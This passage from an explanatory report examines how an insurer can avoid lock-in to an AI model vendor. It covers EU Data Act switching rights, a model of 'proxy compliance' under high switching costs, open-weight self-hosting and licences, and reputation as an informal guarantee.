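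Switching vendors seems to be getting easier. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) argues that customers are less tied to a model vendor than to a business application, because several vendors offer comparable models and the customer keeps its own code. It also finds that AI coding agents work best on tasks with clear requirements and tests. If an insurer already has scored test cases for a claims tool, agents may therefore do much of the work of moving it to another vendor.

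Klotz makes a conceptual argument and does not measure what any company paid to switch. He also expects suppliers of business software to add AI features that make their products harder to leave. The insurer may therefore find its own tool easier to move but the claims software it buys harder to replace.

### Switching under the EU Data Act

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives customers of "data processing services", which include cloud computing, a right to switch providers or move to their own machines. The customer has to give no more than two months' notice, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A transition of up to 30 days normally follows. The provider must give reasonable help and continue the service under the contract during that time, according to the text that Hannes Snellman reproduces.

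Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge for the direct costs of a switch. After that, they may not charge for switching at all, and the law firm DLA Piper notes that this ban includes fees for transferring data out. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists costs that will remain, such as testing and reconnecting applications, paying two providers during the move, and penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. A customer that keeps both services running may still have to pay for transferring data between them. The ban will probably matter little to the insurer, because prompts and test files take up little space and most of its expense is staff time.

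According to Travers Smith's *The Data Act's changes to cloud services contracts*, the customer may take its inputs, outputs and settings with it, but not material the vendor protects as intellectual property or a trade secret. The insurer's prompts and claim files should therefore be portable. The fine-tuned model is harder to classify, because its weights combine the insurer's examples with the vendor's work.

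The Act does not guarantee that prompts will work equally well with another provider. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* explains that only providers of basic computing infrastructure must help customers get equivalent functions after they switch. Providers of software and development platforms must offer open interfaces free of charge.

The Act's coverage of AI services is also unsettled. The law firm Latham & Watkins leaves the question open, but mentions exceptions for heavily customised services and those that customers are only testing. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs argues that a service is probably outside the Act if the user pays only for answers, that enterprise plans with their own workspaces, retention controls and fine-tuned models come closer to being covered, and that model services hosted by large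 cloud companies are covered. If the post is right, the insurer could have stronger switching rights when it uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock than when it buys directly from Anthropic.

The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, published on 29 October 2026, includes clauses on switching, termination and continuity of service. They are voluntary, but they give the insurer a starting point that the vendor did not write. According to A-Team Insight, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require a European insurer to have an exit strategy with a transition period, as well as contract terms on audit and access. The insurer can therefore tell the vendor that it cannot legally sign without them.

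None of these rules would stop the two-week shutdown. The provider must continue the service that the contract describes, and most contracts allow the vendor to retire models.

### How lock-in can reduce the vendor's effort

High switching costs may also make a vendor less careful. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that chooses how open its system is to inspection and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The customer adopts the system and then decides how closely to monitor it. Closer monitoring makes any harm more likely to leave usable evidence, which lets the customer recover part of its loss and a regulator penalise the vendor.

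A customer that cannot easily leave has less power to obtain compensation. In the model, a customer with evidence recovers a share δ/(1 + *s*) of its loss, where *s* is the switching cost and δ is the share it would recover if switching were free. As *s* rises, the customer gains less from evidence, so it monitors less. The vendor then expects fewer penalties and puts less effort into preventing harm. It still does just enough to meet the customer's purchasing requirements, so its documentation looks the same. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance".

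In their worked example, δ is 1 and there is a 60% chance of harm if the vendor makes no effort.

| Switching cost *s* | Share of loss recovered with evidence | Vendor's effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.23 | 37% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.33 | 27% |
| 0 (calculated from the same equations) | 100% | 0.39 | 21% |

Even when switching is free, about a third of the original risk remains. In the model, independent audits reduce the risk further because they expose the vendor to penalties without relying on the customer's monitoring. Strong enough audits raise the vendor's effort to the socially best level regardless of the switching cost, and in this example they eliminate the harm. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit does little if the auditor lacks independence or real access.

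The figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate its size. The model has one vendor, a single round of decisions and no role for reputation. It assumes that the customer adopts any system that meets the purchasing requirements, even though they can observe the vendor's effort beforehand. If customers rejected careless vendors before adoption, competition would provide some of the missing discipline.

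The model is more relevant to hidden decisions than to retirement, which the insurer would notice without monitoring. A locked-in insurer might, for instance, stop checking a sample of the tool's invoice readings because it could do little about any errors. The vendor would then lose one of its few sources of evidence that an update had gone wrong.

### Running a copy of the model

Some developers publish a model's weights for others to download. A customer can run such an open-weight model on its own or rented computers and make decisions that would otherwise belong to the vendor.

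| Decision | Vendor's hosted model | Customer's copy of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop using a version | Vendor | Customer |
| Filters around the model | Vendor, apart from adjustable settings | Customer |
| Refusals trained into the model | Vendor | Customer, if the licence allows retraining and it has the skills |
| Storing and reading requests | Vendor, within the contract and the law | Customer, within the law |
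| Permitted uses | Vendor's usage policy | Developer's licence |
| Whether to publish a successor's weights | Vendor | Developer |

If the insurer had its own copy of the model, it could ignore the shutdown notice. It would still have to follow the model's licence, and licences differ. Bridge and colleagues advise customers to check that their licence permits commercial use and fine-tuning. They mention Meta's licence for its Llama models and the standard Apache 2.0 licence as examples.

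An insurer that relies on open models can keep the ones it has, but it has no right to their successors, and the developer decides whether it gets anything better. Xu and colleagues note that Meta made Llama's weights widely available through 2025, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction in August 2025, when it published the gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 but kept its flagship models closed. In Xu and colleagues' theory, a developer may restrict openness to stop customers from switching.

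Possession alone gives a customer limited control over a model. A vendor may also install a proprietary model on the customer's machines, but under the toolkit's clause the customer may run it only during the contract term. The insurer would have the weights on its own servers but no right to use them after the contract ended. It would also depend on the vendor for security patches. Bridge and colleagues recommend placing the model in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it if the vendor becomes insolvent.

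Self-hosting can be expensive. If keeping a model available costs $40,000 a month, the figure used earlier, the insurer would pay $480,000 a year, eight times its assumed $60,000 bill for a hosted service. A smaller model would cost less. Klotz also points out that open models lag behind the leading commercial ones. The gap may hardly matter for reading plumbers' invoices, but it could rule out open models for a tool that has to investigate a complicated claim on its own.

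Renting an open model from a host is a sensible compromise for many customers. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges customers to run them on its cloud. If a host stopped offering an open model, the insurer could take the same weights to another host, and its prompts should work much as before. The host would process the insurer's requests, so the insurer would give up some control over logs, but it would avoid most of the cost of running its own machines.

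A customer that takes over the filters also becomes responsible for safety. No vendor compares its traffic with that of other accounts to spot an attack, and a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw cannot recall downloaded copies. This is manageable for a model that reads invoices. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, moving control to the customer removes a safeguard for people outside the contract. The insurer's interest in keeping an old model does not justify publishing the weights of every new model.

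### Reputation and repeat business

Relational contract theory explains why companies often keep promises that no court would enforce. A vendor that breaks such a promise gains once but may lose future business. It will keep the promise if the future profit it expects to lose is larger than the immediate gain.

Suppose the vendor would save $50,000 by switching off the insurer's model in two weeks instead of waiting a year. The vendor earns a profit of $20,000 a year from the insurer, and the relationship has an 80% chance of continuing each year, so the expected future profit is $80,000. If the insurer would certainly leave after a sudden shutdown, the vendor does better to wait. If the chance of its leaving is only 50%, the expected loss falls to $40,000 and the vendor switches the model off early.

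Reputation therefore gives customers weak protection when they have few other vendors to choose from. All five large vendors retire old models, so a customer that leaves one vendor over a retirement will eventually face a retirement at the next. The protection is weaker still when changes are hidden. If the insurer had only a 50% chance of noticing a lower-quality setting, the vendor's expected loss would halve again, to $20,000. Anthropic withdrew its hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5 only after readers had found it in the system card.

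A vendor loses little when one small customer leaves. Hopkins and colleagues observe that large business users can have notable influence over model providers, while individual consumers have influence mainly as a group. The protests over GPT-4o won ChatGPT's paying subscribers about six more months of access to the model, but no lasting right to it.

Some evidence suggests that informal relationships help in ordinary outsourcing. Klotz cites a review of 191 articles on outsourced information technology, which found that trust and good communication affected success independently of the contract's terms. This may not hold for customers that buy AI through a web page. An outsourcing customer usually deals with people it knows, who can warn it about a change or agree to a delay, while the insurer may get only an automated email.

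Easy switching makes the insurer's threat to leave more credible. But if the insurer sends each request to whichever vendor is cheapest that day, no vendor expects enough future profit from that insurer to justify keeping a costly promise.

Small customers benefit from sharing a model with large ones, because a vendor cannot shut the model down for the insurer alone without a special arrangement. If a large bank objects to the two-week deadline and the vendor postpones it for everyone, the insurer gains time without asking. The insurer loses that protection if the bank has negotiated its own extension or pays for a dedicated copy, since the bank then has little reason to object.
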